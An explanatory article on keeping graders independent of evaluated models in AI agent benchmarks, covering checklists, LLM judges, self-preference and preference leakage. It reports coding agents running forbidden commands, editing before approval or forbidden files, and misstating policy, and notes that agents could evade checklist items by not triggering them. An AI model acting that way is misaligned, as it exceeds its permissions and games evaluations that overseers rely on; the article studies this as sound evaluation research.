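# Keeping the Grader Independent of the Evaluated Model in AI Agent Benchmarks

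## Trajectories, checklists and judges

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI agents. An agent is a large language model that works toward a goal by reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for programming agents, consists of real bug reports from open-source software projects. The agent gets a report and a copy of the project's code, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes that fixes the bug. The benchmark software then runs the project's unit tests, short programs that each check one behavior of the code, and counts the task as solved if they pass. Some things that benchmark builders want to measure have no such test, and many builders now use AI models to grade them. These graders often come from the same few companies as the models under test, and are sometimes the same models.

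### What a final test can miss

Unit tests take few resources to run and leave little room for opinion. But they check only the finished code, and most software projects also have rules about how the work is done, such as which commands are off limits, when to run the tests, and how to describe a change. An agent can break any of these rules and still produce a working patch.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, measured how often coding agents break the rules of the projects they contribute to. They collected 823 rules from the contributor guidelines of twelve open-source projects, turned each rule into a small checking program, and ran four models on 500 SWE-bench tasks, each model in two agent setups. The patches passed the unit tests in 75 to 94% of runs, depending on the combination of model and setup, but the agents broke 43.1% of the rules that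 applied to their work. One patch for Django, a web framework, passed the full test suite although its new test used a form of true-or-false check that Django's guidelines rule out. In the runs that passed the unit tests, about half of all violations, such as committing changes without first running the tests, showed up only in the record of the agent's actions.

Ignorance of the rules explains part of that 43.1%. The agents had a link to the guidelines and an instruction to look there first, but they tried to open them in only 28.9% of runs. When the researchers put the rules in a local file instead, compliance rose by almost nine percentage points, but agents still broke about a third of the rules. The checking programs also have faults (two engineers who reviewed 150 of them accepted 87%), but these seem unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

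The problem also occurs outside coding. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. Depending on the model and the domain, 27 to 78% of the successes contained a hidden violation, such as breaking company policy or misstating it to the customer. Most of these findings depend on another language model's verdicts, so the exact range should be treated with some caution. *AgentLens* (2026) describes more everyday cases from coding agents. In one batch of 32 reviews, at least 15 reported workflow failures such as skipped steps, edits made before the user had approved them, or a failure to stop at a mandatory checkpoint. Other reviews described edits to forbidden files.

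A pass-or-fail result can also be too harsh. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, describe three runs of one spreadsheet task that all failed the official test. Judged by their logs, the first run met three of the task's nine requirements, the second met five, and the third met all nine. For reasons like these, *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) recommends that coding benchmarks report the final result separately from measures of the process.

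### One task, from request to verdicts

An invented example shows how such a measure works. A small Python library has a function, `parse_duration`, that converts text such as "90m" to seconds. A user asks an agent to make the function reject negative durations with an error and to add a test for the new behavior. The repository (the folder with the project's code and history) contains a policy file with two rules. Every function that an agent adds or changes must have type annotations, which state what kinds of values the function takes and returns. Agents must never run `pip install`, the command that downloads extra packages. The software that runs the agent also gives it a standing instruction to run the full test suite after the last edit.

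The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It opens the policy file and the file that contains `parse_duration`.
2. It writes a helper function, `check_sign`, without type annotations, and calls it from `parse_duration`, which already has them.
3. It runs `pip install` to get a package that generates random inputs, tries a few hundred of them, finds no problem and uninstalls the package.
4. It adds a test for negative durations.
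5. It runs the full test suite, which passes, and tells the user that the work is done.

A **trajectory** is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Suppose an agent installs a package with a forbidden command and later removes it. The run passes the unit tests, and there is no trace of the command in the finished code because the package is gone.

A **checklist**, which many papers call a rubric, is a list of yes-or-no requirements, or **items**, for one task. A **judge**, usually a language model, reads the trajectory and decides for each item whether the agent met it.

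| Item | Source of the requirement | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does `parse_duration` reject negative durations with an error? | User's request | Yes | Step 2; tests pass in step 5 |
| 2. Did the agent add a test for negative durations? | User's request | Yes | Step 4 |
| 3. Do all functions that the agent added or changed have type annotations? | Policy file | No | `check_sign` has none |
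| 4. Did the agent avoid running `pip install` throughout? | Policy file | No | Step 3 |
| 5. Did the agent run the full test suite after its last edit? | Standing instruction | Yes | Step 5 |

If an agent passes three of five checklist items, a benchmark might report a score of 60%, or it might require all five and give the run a zero.

Even in this simple case, the result depends on who wrote the items and who applied them. If item 3 had been "Does `parse_duration` have type annotations?", the run would have passed it. A hasty judge could also pass the run on the original wording by checking the main function and overlooking the helper. Without item 4, no one would have caught the `pip install`.

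### Who does what

Producing such a table involves several roles. A *task author* writes the request and prepares the repository, including any rules the agent should follow. The *scaffold* is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, instructions and a working environment. Anthropic's Claude Code is a commercial example. The *evaluated model* is the one whose score the benchmark reports. Scores are comparable because builders can run different evaluated models in the same scaffold on the same tasks.

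Some builders also run a *reference agent*, whose trajectories they use to design the grading. In the example, a trial run might show that agents tend to install packages on this task, which would be a reason to include an item about `pip install`. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of rule-following by coding agents, uses a reference agent that is not among the models it tests.

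The *checklist author* is the model or person that writes the items, and the judge applies them. Together they form the *grader*. *Human reviewers* usually check a sample of the items and remove or fix any that are vague or that no evidence could settle. They sometimes check a sample of the verdicts too.

Not every benchmark fills all of these roles. Dang and colleagues need no judge because checking programs, written by a language model, produce the verdicts. Qin, Yin and Wang use no reference agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote their checklist items from the task's instructions and official tests before seeing any trajectory. The judge is GPT-5.4-mini, from a different developer, and it may abstain when it cannot decide an item from the log.

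Benchmark builders sometimes use a model they are testing as a grader too. In the τ-bench study, Cao and colleagues evaluated three models, including GPT-5, and used GPT-5 to judge all three.

### From ratings to yes-or-no verdicts

Language models graded other models' answers before checklists became common. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguish two older styles: pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, and direct assessment, in which it rates one answer on a numerical scale. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, objected that the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems, and that a reader cannot tell from a single overall score, such as 3 out of 5, which part of the instruction the model got wrong.

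InFoBench breaks 500 written instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions and reports the share of all questions that a model's answers satisfy. Three human experts graded the same answers using both these questions and ratings from 1 to 5. They agreed with each other more on the yes-or-no questions, especially for the harder instructions. GPT-4 was accurate enough to take over the judging at lower cost.

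People still wrote the InFoBench questions. One subject expert drafted each instruction with its questions, and a second expert checked them until the two agreed. This is slow and expensive, and agent benchmarks need many such items. OctoBench has 7,098 for 217 tasks, about 33 per task. So builders used models to write them as well.

An early case is *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,024 requests from real chatbot users. Lin, Deng and colleagues combined output from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus into a checklist of five to ten questions per request, which people then reviewed. They used two models to reduce the bias of relying on one, and they cite earlier evidence that a language model prefers its own outputs. Yet both models also appear in the benchmark's ranking, and GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge and one of the three baselines against which the benchmark compares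 every other model. Adding a second model may well have reduced the influence of the first on the checklists, but it did not make the grader independent of the models under test.

The WildBench judge also read the checklist only as guidance, then gave a rating from 1 to 10 or chose between two answers, without answering the questions one by one. Later methods base the score on a verdict for each question, and they differ mainly in where the questions come from. TICK (2024) has a model turn each instruction directly into yes-or-no questions, according to Zhou and Tan's survey of such methods, *AutoChecklist* (2026). In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people choose the qualities that matter, such as fluency, and write a few seed questions for each. GPT-4o then generates more questions from these and filters them into one list for a whole dataset. In *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues,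 2025), GPT-4o writes five to ten questions per task once, and much smaller models can then use them to judge any number of answers.

The main arguments for checklist grading are that it is more consistent and costs less. Lee and colleagues tested twelve judge models and found that average agreement among them rose by 0.45 when yes-or-no questions replaced rating scales. Wei and colleagues report costs more than fifty times lower in large evaluations and a ranking of models that still closely matched human preferences. It is less clear whether checklists make grades more accurate. Adding them to WildBench raised the correlation with human votes only from 0.905 to 0.925, and *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that they do not always improve an evaluation.

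Agreement among judges also doesn't prove fairness, since judges can agree on a checklist whose items happen to suit one model. Precise items don't guarantee impartial verdicts either. Pombal and colleagues found that, even when a program could settle every item, some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed item when the output was their own. How does a benchmark score change when the evaluated model or a related model writes the checklist, supplies the runs it is based on, or judges the results?

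## How a reference agent is used to build a checklist

OctoBench deals with part of this problem by not testing GPT-5.1, the OpenAI model that Ding and colleagues used to produce the reference runs and write the checklists. The benchmark's 217 tasks use 34 environments, which are packaged projects with all the files and software an agent needs. The agents work in the Claude Code, Kilo and Droid scaffolds.

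### Writing the tasks

The research team started from material that contains instructions, such as a project's policy file. For each task, they chose one main source of rules and wrote a request around it. The request had to make those rules apply, a judge had to be able to give a clear yes or no on each rule, and a capable agent had to be able to do the work. For tasks about the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a session), the team collected rules that agents often break in practice and paired them with requests that tempt an agent to break them.

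Ding and colleagues wrote 72 tasks by hand, then used a model they do not name to expand the set to 217. The model therefore produced about two thirds of the tasks, and people checked a sample of those.

The curators also checked that the instructions within a task did not contradict each other, because contradictions would make it impossible for an agent to pass every item. A separate set of 32 tasks deliberately includes conflicting instructions to test which one each model follows.

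### Why the task text is not enough

A model can write a checklist from the request and the official tests alone, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did for Qin, Yin and Wang. In OctoBench, a checklist written this way would miss many of the rules, because an agent gets instructions from seven kinds of source and the user never sees some of them.

| Source | Contents | Can the user see it? | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
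| System prompt | Standing instructions for the session | Yes, or partly | 100% |
| User's request | The task, sometimes over several messages | Yes | 100% |
| Tool definitions | The tools available and the inputs each one accepts | No | 91% |
| System reminders | Messages that the scaffold inserts during the run | No | 73% |
| Policy files | The project's rules for agents | Yes | 54% |
| Skill files | Instructions for a particular procedure | Yes | 22% |
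| Memory files | Saved preferences and progress from earlier work | Yes, or partly | 15% |

Scaffolds also differ in how they deliver the same material. Claude Code automatically loads a policy file named CLAUDE.md when a conversation starts, while Kilo and Droid use a file named AGENTS.md. A scaffold may shorten a policy file or load a skill file only under certain conditions. The files in the project folder therefore don't show exactly which instructions reached the model.

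Some rules also apply only after the agent takes a particular action. Suppose the policy file in the `parse_duration` example had a third rule requiring an agent that creates a new file to mention it in the project's changelog, a running list of changes. This rule would apply to an agent that creates a new file for its test, but not to one that adds the test to an existing file.

A trajectory solves both problems, since it records what the model actually received and which actions it took.

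### From sixteen runs to one list

The construction of a checklist has five steps:

1. The GPT-5.1 agent attempts the task 16 times, each time from the beginning. A logging program sits between the scaffold and the model and saves every request and response.
2. Software converts each log to a standard format with the messages and tool definitions in order. It removes duplicates and shortens very long outputs.
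3. GPT-5.1 reads each trajectory and lists all the constraints it finds as yes-or-no items, sorted by source. Each item has to make sense without the others and must not mention details of that particular run.
4. GPT-5.1 merges the lists for the task into one and removes repeated items.
5. People and a language model review the merged list.

Ding and colleagues do not explain why they used 16 runs, but separate runs take different paths, so more runs give more chances to trigger a conditional rule. They also write in an appendix that GPT-5.1 processed each task once when generating checklists, which is hard to reconcile with 16 trajectories unless they mean once per trajectory.

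The reference agent doesn't have to behave well for this to work. If it ran `pip install` in all 16 attempts, the policy file in the log would still forbid the command, and GPT-5.1 could still write an item about it. The checklist depends mostly on the instructions recorded in the log, and the agent's choices matter mainly through the rules they trigger.

About 79% of the 7,098 items concern compliance with formats, styles and policies. Another 12.5% are about whether the agent wrote the required code, and only 2.2% are about whether it added or ran tests. An agent could therefore score fairly well on OctoBench even if its code does not work.

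### How sound the items are

Besides the general review, people spot-checked 20% of the checklists. The team also sampled items from every instruction source and item type, and two people independently compared each sampled item with the evidence. They checked that the item was clear enough for a yes-or-no answer, came from an explicit instruction, and did not repeat or contradict another item. Over 95% of the sampled items passed all three checks.

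Some faulty items were ambiguous or combined several requirements. Others required something that no instruction had stated, or a judgment of quality with no clear line between pass and fail. Some conditional items did not make clear when they applied, and some near-duplicates remained after merging. Most defects were in items about tool definitions and skill files. Items from system prompts and memory files were the most reliable, because the reviewers could check them directly against the text.

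Because the lists are long, even an error rate below 5% can leave faulty items in them. At 4%, a list of 33 items would contain 1.3 faulty ones on average. A faulty item does not always lead to a wrong verdict, and one wrong verdict in 33 barely changes the share of items passed. But if the benchmark requires an agent to pass every item, one wrong verdict can decide the result.

The audit also started from existing items, so it could find a bad item more easily than a missing one. An item can pass all three checks and still happen to suit one model's way of working.

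### Turning verdicts into scores

OctoBench reports two scores. The **instance success rate** (ISR) is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every applicable item. The **check item success rate** (CSR) is the share of applicable items that the agent passes on each task, averaged over the tasks.

In symbols, let *N* be the number of tasks and *K<sub>i</sub>* the set of items that apply to task *i*. Let *r<sub>i,k</sub>* be 1 if the judge passes item *k* on that task and 0 if not. Then:

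$$\text{ISR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,r_{i,k}=1 \text{ for every } k \in K_i\,\right]$$

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|K_i|}\sum_{k \in K_i} r_{i,k}$$

The bold 1 in the first formula equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and |*K<sub>i</sub>*| is the number of items in the set.

An agent that passes three of five items on one task and all 30 on another has an ISR of 50%, because it has a perfect result on one of the two tasks. Its CSR is the average of 60% and 100%, which is 80%. Pooling all the items would give 33 of 35, or 94%. CSR gives each task equal weight, so a single item counts for more on a short list.

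Conditional items that the agent never triggers are not counted in *K<sub>i</sub>*. In the `parse_duration` example, the agent passed three of its five items. With the changelog rule added, an agent that created no new file would still score three out of five, while one that created a file but did not update the changelog would score three out of six.

This is fairer than passing or failing an agent on a rule that did not apply to it. But two models can then face different checklists on the same task, and a model can avoid some items by doing less. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and call for protection against agents that deliberately avoid triggering conditional rules. Presumably the judge also decides whether each item applies, which gives it a second way to influence the score.

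Ding and colleagues ran each of eight models three times per task. CSR was about 80 to 86%, but ISR was only about 10 to 28%. Much of this gap comes from the length of the checklists. An agent with an independent 85% chance of passing each of 33 items would pass all of them less than 1% of the time. The actual ISR figures are much higher, so failures must be concentrated in certain tasks and items.

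MiniMax (2026), a Chinese AI developer whose staff co-wrote the benchmark, announced its public release under the name OctoCodingBench on January 14, 2026. The dataset page for MiniMax's *OctoCodingBench* (2026) lists higher scores than the paper does for every model that appears in both.

| Model | Developer | CSR, paper | ISR, paper | ISR, public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 85.6% | 28.1% | 36.2% |
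| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 83.9% | 18.2% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 80.9% | 14.7% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 81.1% | 14.7% | 22.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 80.1% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 80.4% | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | 80.3% | 9.8% | 13.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 79.8% | 9.7% | not listed |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | not tested | not tested | 26.0% |

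The choice of tasks may explain much of the difference. The public release has 72 tasks and 2,422 items, and 72 is also the number of tasks the team wrote by hand. MiniMax also defines CSR there as passed items divided by all items, the pooled figure from the example above, rather than as the average over tasks, so the two sets of scores should not be mixed.

The scaffold also matters a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ISR of 20% in Kilo and 40% in Droid, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 17% in Claude Code and 4% in Kilo. These comparisons are imperfect because the mix of instructions also differs. For example, Ding and colleagues report results for skill files, which gave most models trouble, only in Claude Code.

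### Who held each role

To separate the grader from the tested models, Ding and colleagues specify that the reference agent and all models used to construct checklists "are fixed and are not drawn from the evaluated model set." "Fixed" means that every tested model is graded with a checklist from the same source. In stating this rule, they do not mention judges, people, or the model that expanded the tasks.

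| Role in OctoBench | Who held it | Overlap with the tested models |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the 72 original tasks | The research team | MiniMax staff on the team; two MiniMax models tested |
| Author of the other 145 tasks | An unnamed model | Unknown |
| Reference agent | GPT-5.1 | None |
| Checklist author | GPT-5.1 | None |
| Checklist reviewers | The research team and an unnamed model | MiniMax staff on the team |
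| First judge | GPT-5.1 | None |
| Second judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tested itself, as was Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Third judge | Gemini 3 Pro | Tested itself |

The separation is strongest for the reference agent and the checklist author. None of the eight tested models comes from OpenAI, so GPT-5.1 could not favor itself or a closely related model. But GPT-5.1 both wrote the checklist items and served as one of the three judges. If it misreads an instruction when writing an item, it may well make the same mistake when judging, and the other two judges have to work from the same faulty item.

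Two of the three judges graded their own output. Ding and colleagues calculate ISR and CSR separately for each judge and average them, which limits the influence of any one judge. They report no sign of self-preference, but averaging cannot remove a bias completely. If one judge raises its own model's ISR by six points and the other two are neutral, the published average still rises by two.

MiniMax's involvement creates a different kind of overlap. Eight of the paper's fifteen authors list the company as an affiliation, and the research team wrote the original tasks and reviewed the checklists. In its announcement, MiniMax pointed out that M2.1 had outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and it recommended checklists of this kind as a training signal for new models. A developer that trained a model on similar checklists would probably gain an advantage on the benchmark even if the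 judges were unbiased, and excluding GPT-5.1 from the test does not prevent this. There is no evidence that MiniMax trained M2.1 this way, and the top score went to an Anthropic model.

Outsiders also had limited ways to check the results. When MiniMax released the tasks and checklists in January 2026, it listed the evaluation code as coming soon. The public files omit full trajectories by default, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this limits outside audits.

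### When the reference agent supplies the answer

A reference agent can also produce the correct output for a task. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one this way to test agents on geographic information systems (GIS), the software analysts use for maps and other spatial data. A typical task is to count the destinations within a mile of each starting point. The agent being tested must return a data file, which a program compares with a reference file.

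The tasks come from GIS Stack Exchange, a forum where professionals ask each other for help. The researchers collected about 110,000 discussions and used a keyword filter to cut them to 27,000. A GIS expert checked early batches of 50 to 100 discussions and corrected the screening instructions until GPT-5-mini's choices matched the expert's. The model then screened the discussions in two rounds and kept about 2,000. The researchers moved each problem to new data from one of six areas, such as New York City or the Randstad in the Netherlands, so that an agent could not recall an answer from the forum. After further checks and the removal of duplicates, 349 tasks remained.

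Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the reference solutions. Pothuri and colleagues left it out of the test so that no model would be tested on tasks whose reference solutions it had helped write.

The tested agents can work with the data only through a fixed set of 128 functions, for example to draw a zone around a point or cut one map layer to the shape of another. Fable 5 could also open the data directly and write any Python code to work out the right answer. But its final solution had to use only the same 128 functions, and running that solution produced the reference file. The tools are therefore sufficient to produce the reference answer, and the extra access gave Fable 5 a second way to check it.

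The solutions then went through several checks:

- A program compared every step with the real definitions of the functions. It caught invented functions, misspelled inputs, and steps that relied on a result no earlier step had produced.
- A model could repair faulty sequences, but it was not allowed to change the task. If the 128 functions could not do the job, the task was out.
- The benchmark software ran each remaining solution and kept the task only if the output file had the required form.
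- Three GIS experts, all authors of the paper, traced the solutions by hand, opened intermediate files and looked at the resulting maps.

The experts found mistakes that the automatic checks had missed because the faulty solutions ran without errors and gave plausible results. Some solutions calculated areas or distances in degrees of latitude and longitude when the task needed units such as meters. Others filled in a column using data that did not exist, which left only zeros or blanks. Some tasks required a column name in the output that the request had never mentioned. The researchers removed ambiguous tasks rather than trying to rewrite them.

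This review matters because Fable 5's Python code and its final solution are not independent. If the model misunderstands a request, the two may agree and both be wrong.

### What exact matching can and cannot settle

GISAgentBench passes an output if it has the right structure and its values match the reference within a tolerance, 0.01% by default. No model acts as a judge, which rules out self-preference in the verdicts. The best of the six tested models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 32.7% of the tasks.

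Comparing outputs also leaves agents free to choose their own method. On the task of counting destinations within a mile, Fable 5's solution had 11 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with a different method that took nine calls and replaced several of those steps with a single function.

Agents need this freedom. As a separate diagnostic, Pothuri and colleagues measured how many of the reference solution's types of operation each agent performed. They counted an operation as unnecessary if some model had solved the task without it or an equivalent. In 156 of the 349 tasks (45%), at least one operation was unnecessary. The true share may be higher, since this method can find unnecessary operations only in tasks that some model solved. A checklist that required every step of the reference run would have failed correct work. OctoBench reduces this risk by drawing its checklist items from instructions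 and leaving out details of the run.

But an exact match can still depend on the reference agent's choices. One task asked for a point inside each neighborhood of the San Francisco Bay Area and its coordinates in a specified map system. Fable 5's solution converted the map to that system before picking the points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the points first and then converted them. The two methods gave different points inside the same neighborhoods, and DeepSeek's output failed with a closeness score of zero. The request told agents to use the specified system to compute coordinates, which gives some support to Fable 5's order. Still, a user who just wanted a point inside each neighborhood could have used either answer.

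It is hard to know how common such cases are. Pothuri and colleagues sorted 1,381 failed runs by cause and attributed 190 to tasks on which all the models failed alike, which they see as a sign of a problem with the task. Some of these tasks may have a reference answer that depends on an unstated choice.

Fable 5's absence from the test also does not remove every connection between the reference and the tested models. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same developer, was one of the six and came second with 29.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini helped select the tasks, and two other OpenAI models took the test. GPT-5-mini only chose among forum discussions, so it probably had less influence than Fable 5, which wrote every reference answer. Opus 4.6 would have an advantage if it tended to make the same arbitrary choices as Fable 5, such as converting a map before picking points on it. Its second place does not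 show whether it had this advantage, because Pothuri and colleagues scored every model only against Fable 5's answers.

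## What it means for a grader to be independent

OctoBench and GISAgentBench both separate the grader from the tested models in some respects and not in others, so "independent" needs a closer definition.

In the strictest sense, a grader is independent of an evaluated model if neither the checklist author nor the judge is that model or a related model, the checklist author has not seen the evaluated model's runs, and the builders froze the checklist items before scoring the model. A benchmark can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so it helps to consider four dimensions separately.

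| Dimension | What to ask | Most independent | Least independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Which grading jobs do outside models hold? | Checklist author and judge | Neither |
| Relation | How close are the grader and the evaluated model? | Different developers, and neither model learned from the other's outputs | The same model |
| Exposure | Whose runs did the author read? | None from tested models | Runs by tested models |
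| Timing | When did the builders freeze the items? | Before scoring any model | After seeing the scores |

A grader can be independent of one model but not another, so a benchmark's grading may be independent for only some of the models on its leaderboard. OctoBench's grading is close to independent for Kimi K2 Thinking, since no model from Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is known to have taken part in it. The grading is not independent for Claude Opus 4.5, because another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was one of the three judges.

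### Roles and relations

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) ranks models for a custom task without human labels. Models from a single pool write the questions, reference answers and scoring criteria, then answer the questions and score each other's answers. A judge must come from a different company than the model it scores, which rules out self-preference and family preference in the verdicts. But a model can still answer questions it wrote. OctoBench, by contrast, keeps the test author separate from the evaluated model, but does so for only one of its three judges.

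Models can also be more or less closely related. The grader can be the evaluated model itself, a sibling (another size or version from the same line), or a more distant model from the same developer. One of the two can also have learned from the other's outputs (distillation), which often happens between models from different companies. Pombal and colleagues count only models of the same family as relatives, but note that most models are probably related to some degree and that how to measure this is an open question.

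One answer is to look at behavior instead of ancestry. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, treat two models as independent if, among equally difficult tasks, a failure by one says nothing about whether the other will fail. For models *i* and *j* and tasks of difficulty *d*, this means:

$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ both fail} \mid d) = P(i \text{ fails} \mid d) \times P(j \text{ fails} \mid d)$$

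If two models each fail 10% of the tasks of a given difficulty, and their failures are independent, both should fail on about 1% of those tasks. If both fail on 4%, they probably share a weakness. Kuai and colleagues estimate a task's difficulty from the share of other models that fail it, and they give more weight to joint failures on easy tasks, where a coincidence is more surprising. They also check whether two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question more often than that answer's general appeal would explain.

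Kuai and colleagues applied both measures to 18 models from six families. The Llama models were closely linked to each other, as expected, but there were also links between GPT-5, a Claude 4.6 model and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three different companies. The more a judge's errors overlapped with a model's, the less reliable its approvals of that model's answers tended to be, with a correlation of about 0.5. They do not establish what causes the overlap, but the result means that benchmark builders can reduce the risk of shared errors, though not remove it, by choosing a judge from another company.

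### What the author saw, and when

In the `parse_duration` example, the agent wrote a helper function without type annotations. An author who had read that run might add an item about annotations on helper functions. The item would be legitimate, since the policy file requires them, but an agent that wrote no helper could never fail it. Reading a tested model's runs can hurt or help that model, depending on whether the author bases items on its mistakes or its good habits. OctoBench's author read only the reference agent's runs.

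Freezing the items before scoring stops the builders from dropping or rewording items once they know which models would benefit. But the longer a fixed checklist has been public, the more likely it is that a new model has trained on it. CoEval avoids this by generating new questions for every run, but then scores from different runs are based on different questions.

### Why a secret checklist is a separate requirement

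An agent can learn what a checklist contains even if an unrelated author wrote it. An experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests how much this could matter. They took tasks on which agents had failed some items, added those items to the user's request as explicit requirements, and compared the scores before and after. The share of tasks with a perfect result rose by 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, 10 for MiniMax-M2.1, 12 for Gemini 3 Pro and 17 for ChatGLM-4.6. Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt, but the rest comes from knowing what the judge will check, and that advantage doesn't depend on who wrote the items.

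Hiding a checklist from every agent does not make the grader independent if a tested model wrote the checklist, because the items can still reflect that model's habits.

### Three problems that people call contamination

Researchers use the word "contamination" for several problems with different remedies. Suppose a developer tests a new coding model on the `parse_duration` task.

**Data contamination** is the presence of test material in a model's training data. For example, if a task and its checklist were on a public website, the model may have already learned that it will fail a checklist item if it installs a package. The usual remedy is to use new or secret tasks.

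**Preference leakage** occurs when a model's score is inflated because the judge is related to the model that generated its training data. For example, GPT-5.1 might judge a model trained on thousands of GPT-5.1 coding sessions. The judge may then too readily accept a final report written in its own style, even if the task is entirely new.

**Test-author self-bias** is a model's tendency to score higher on a test it wrote than on a comparable test by others. If the evaluated model wrote the checklist, it may have listed the steps it usually takes and left out those it usually misses. This can happen even if the judge applies the checklist without error and the task is secret.

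Apartsin and Aperstein call CoEval's questions contamination-free, and they found no word-for-word overlap with five public benchmarks. That is evidence against data contamination, but it doesn't test whether models do better on questions they wrote themselves.

Preference leakage also differs from self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own output, and from family preference, its bias toward the output of models in the same family, whatever those models trained on. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, describe self-preference as a bias of the judge and leakage as a flaw in how researchers set up training and evaluation. To prevent leakage, they used one judge's scores to train a system that ranks children's stories by how well they reflect a given culture, and evaluated it only with a second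 judge from another model family. The second judge had no part in training the system or choosing between versions of it.

### How preference leakage works

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, introduced the term and ran the main experiments. Their account has three parties: a *generator* that produces training data, a *student* that learns from the data, and a judge that scores the student. If *y* is the student's output, *J* is a judge related to the generator, and *J′* is an equally capable judge unrelated to it, leakage occurs when:

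$$\mathbb{E}\left[S_J(y)\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[S_{J'}(y)\right]$$

*S* is the score a judge gives, and the average runs over many prompts and answers. The judges must be equally capable, because a weak judge might overrate the student for other reasons. Equal capability is hard to guarantee in practice.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B as both generators and judges. Labs have since replaced these models, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. Each generator answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers, which gave three students per small model. They started from versions without instruction training to avoid traces of other generators. The judges then compared the students' answers in pairs on two sets of prompts, Arena-Hard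 and AlpacaEval 2.0.

The preference leakage score (PLS) measures how much two judges each favor their own student. Let *W<sub>ij</sub>* be the percentage of comparisons that generator *i*'s student wins according to judge *j*, and let *A<sub>i</sub>* be the average of the two judges' figures for that student:

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

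In one comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o and Gemini each judged their own student to be the better one. GPT-4o gave its student 55.1% of the wins, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%, so GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, while GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average for that student. The PLS is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

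At a PLS of 18.4%, each judge was about nine points above the average of the two, so the score does not mean that a student gained 18 points. It also doesn't identify which judge is at fault, since it would be positive even if one of them were perfectly fair.

| Pair of generators and judges | PLS, Mistral 7B students | PLS, Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
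| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage was clear in four of the six pairs and close to zero in the other two, both of which include LLaMA. Three people also compared answers to 100 of the prompts, and relative to their choices, Gemini favored its students most and LLaMA least. Leakage therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model, perhaps on how distinctive its style is.

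Li and colleagues then varied the relation between generator and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation of the generator to the judge | PLS |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
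| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the two cases of distillation, the judge's preferences reached the student only through an intermediate Mistral model, yet most of the effect remained. The effect was much weaker between models that shared only a developer. A rule based on company names can therefore exclude a distantly related model that poses little risk and admit a distilled model that poses more.

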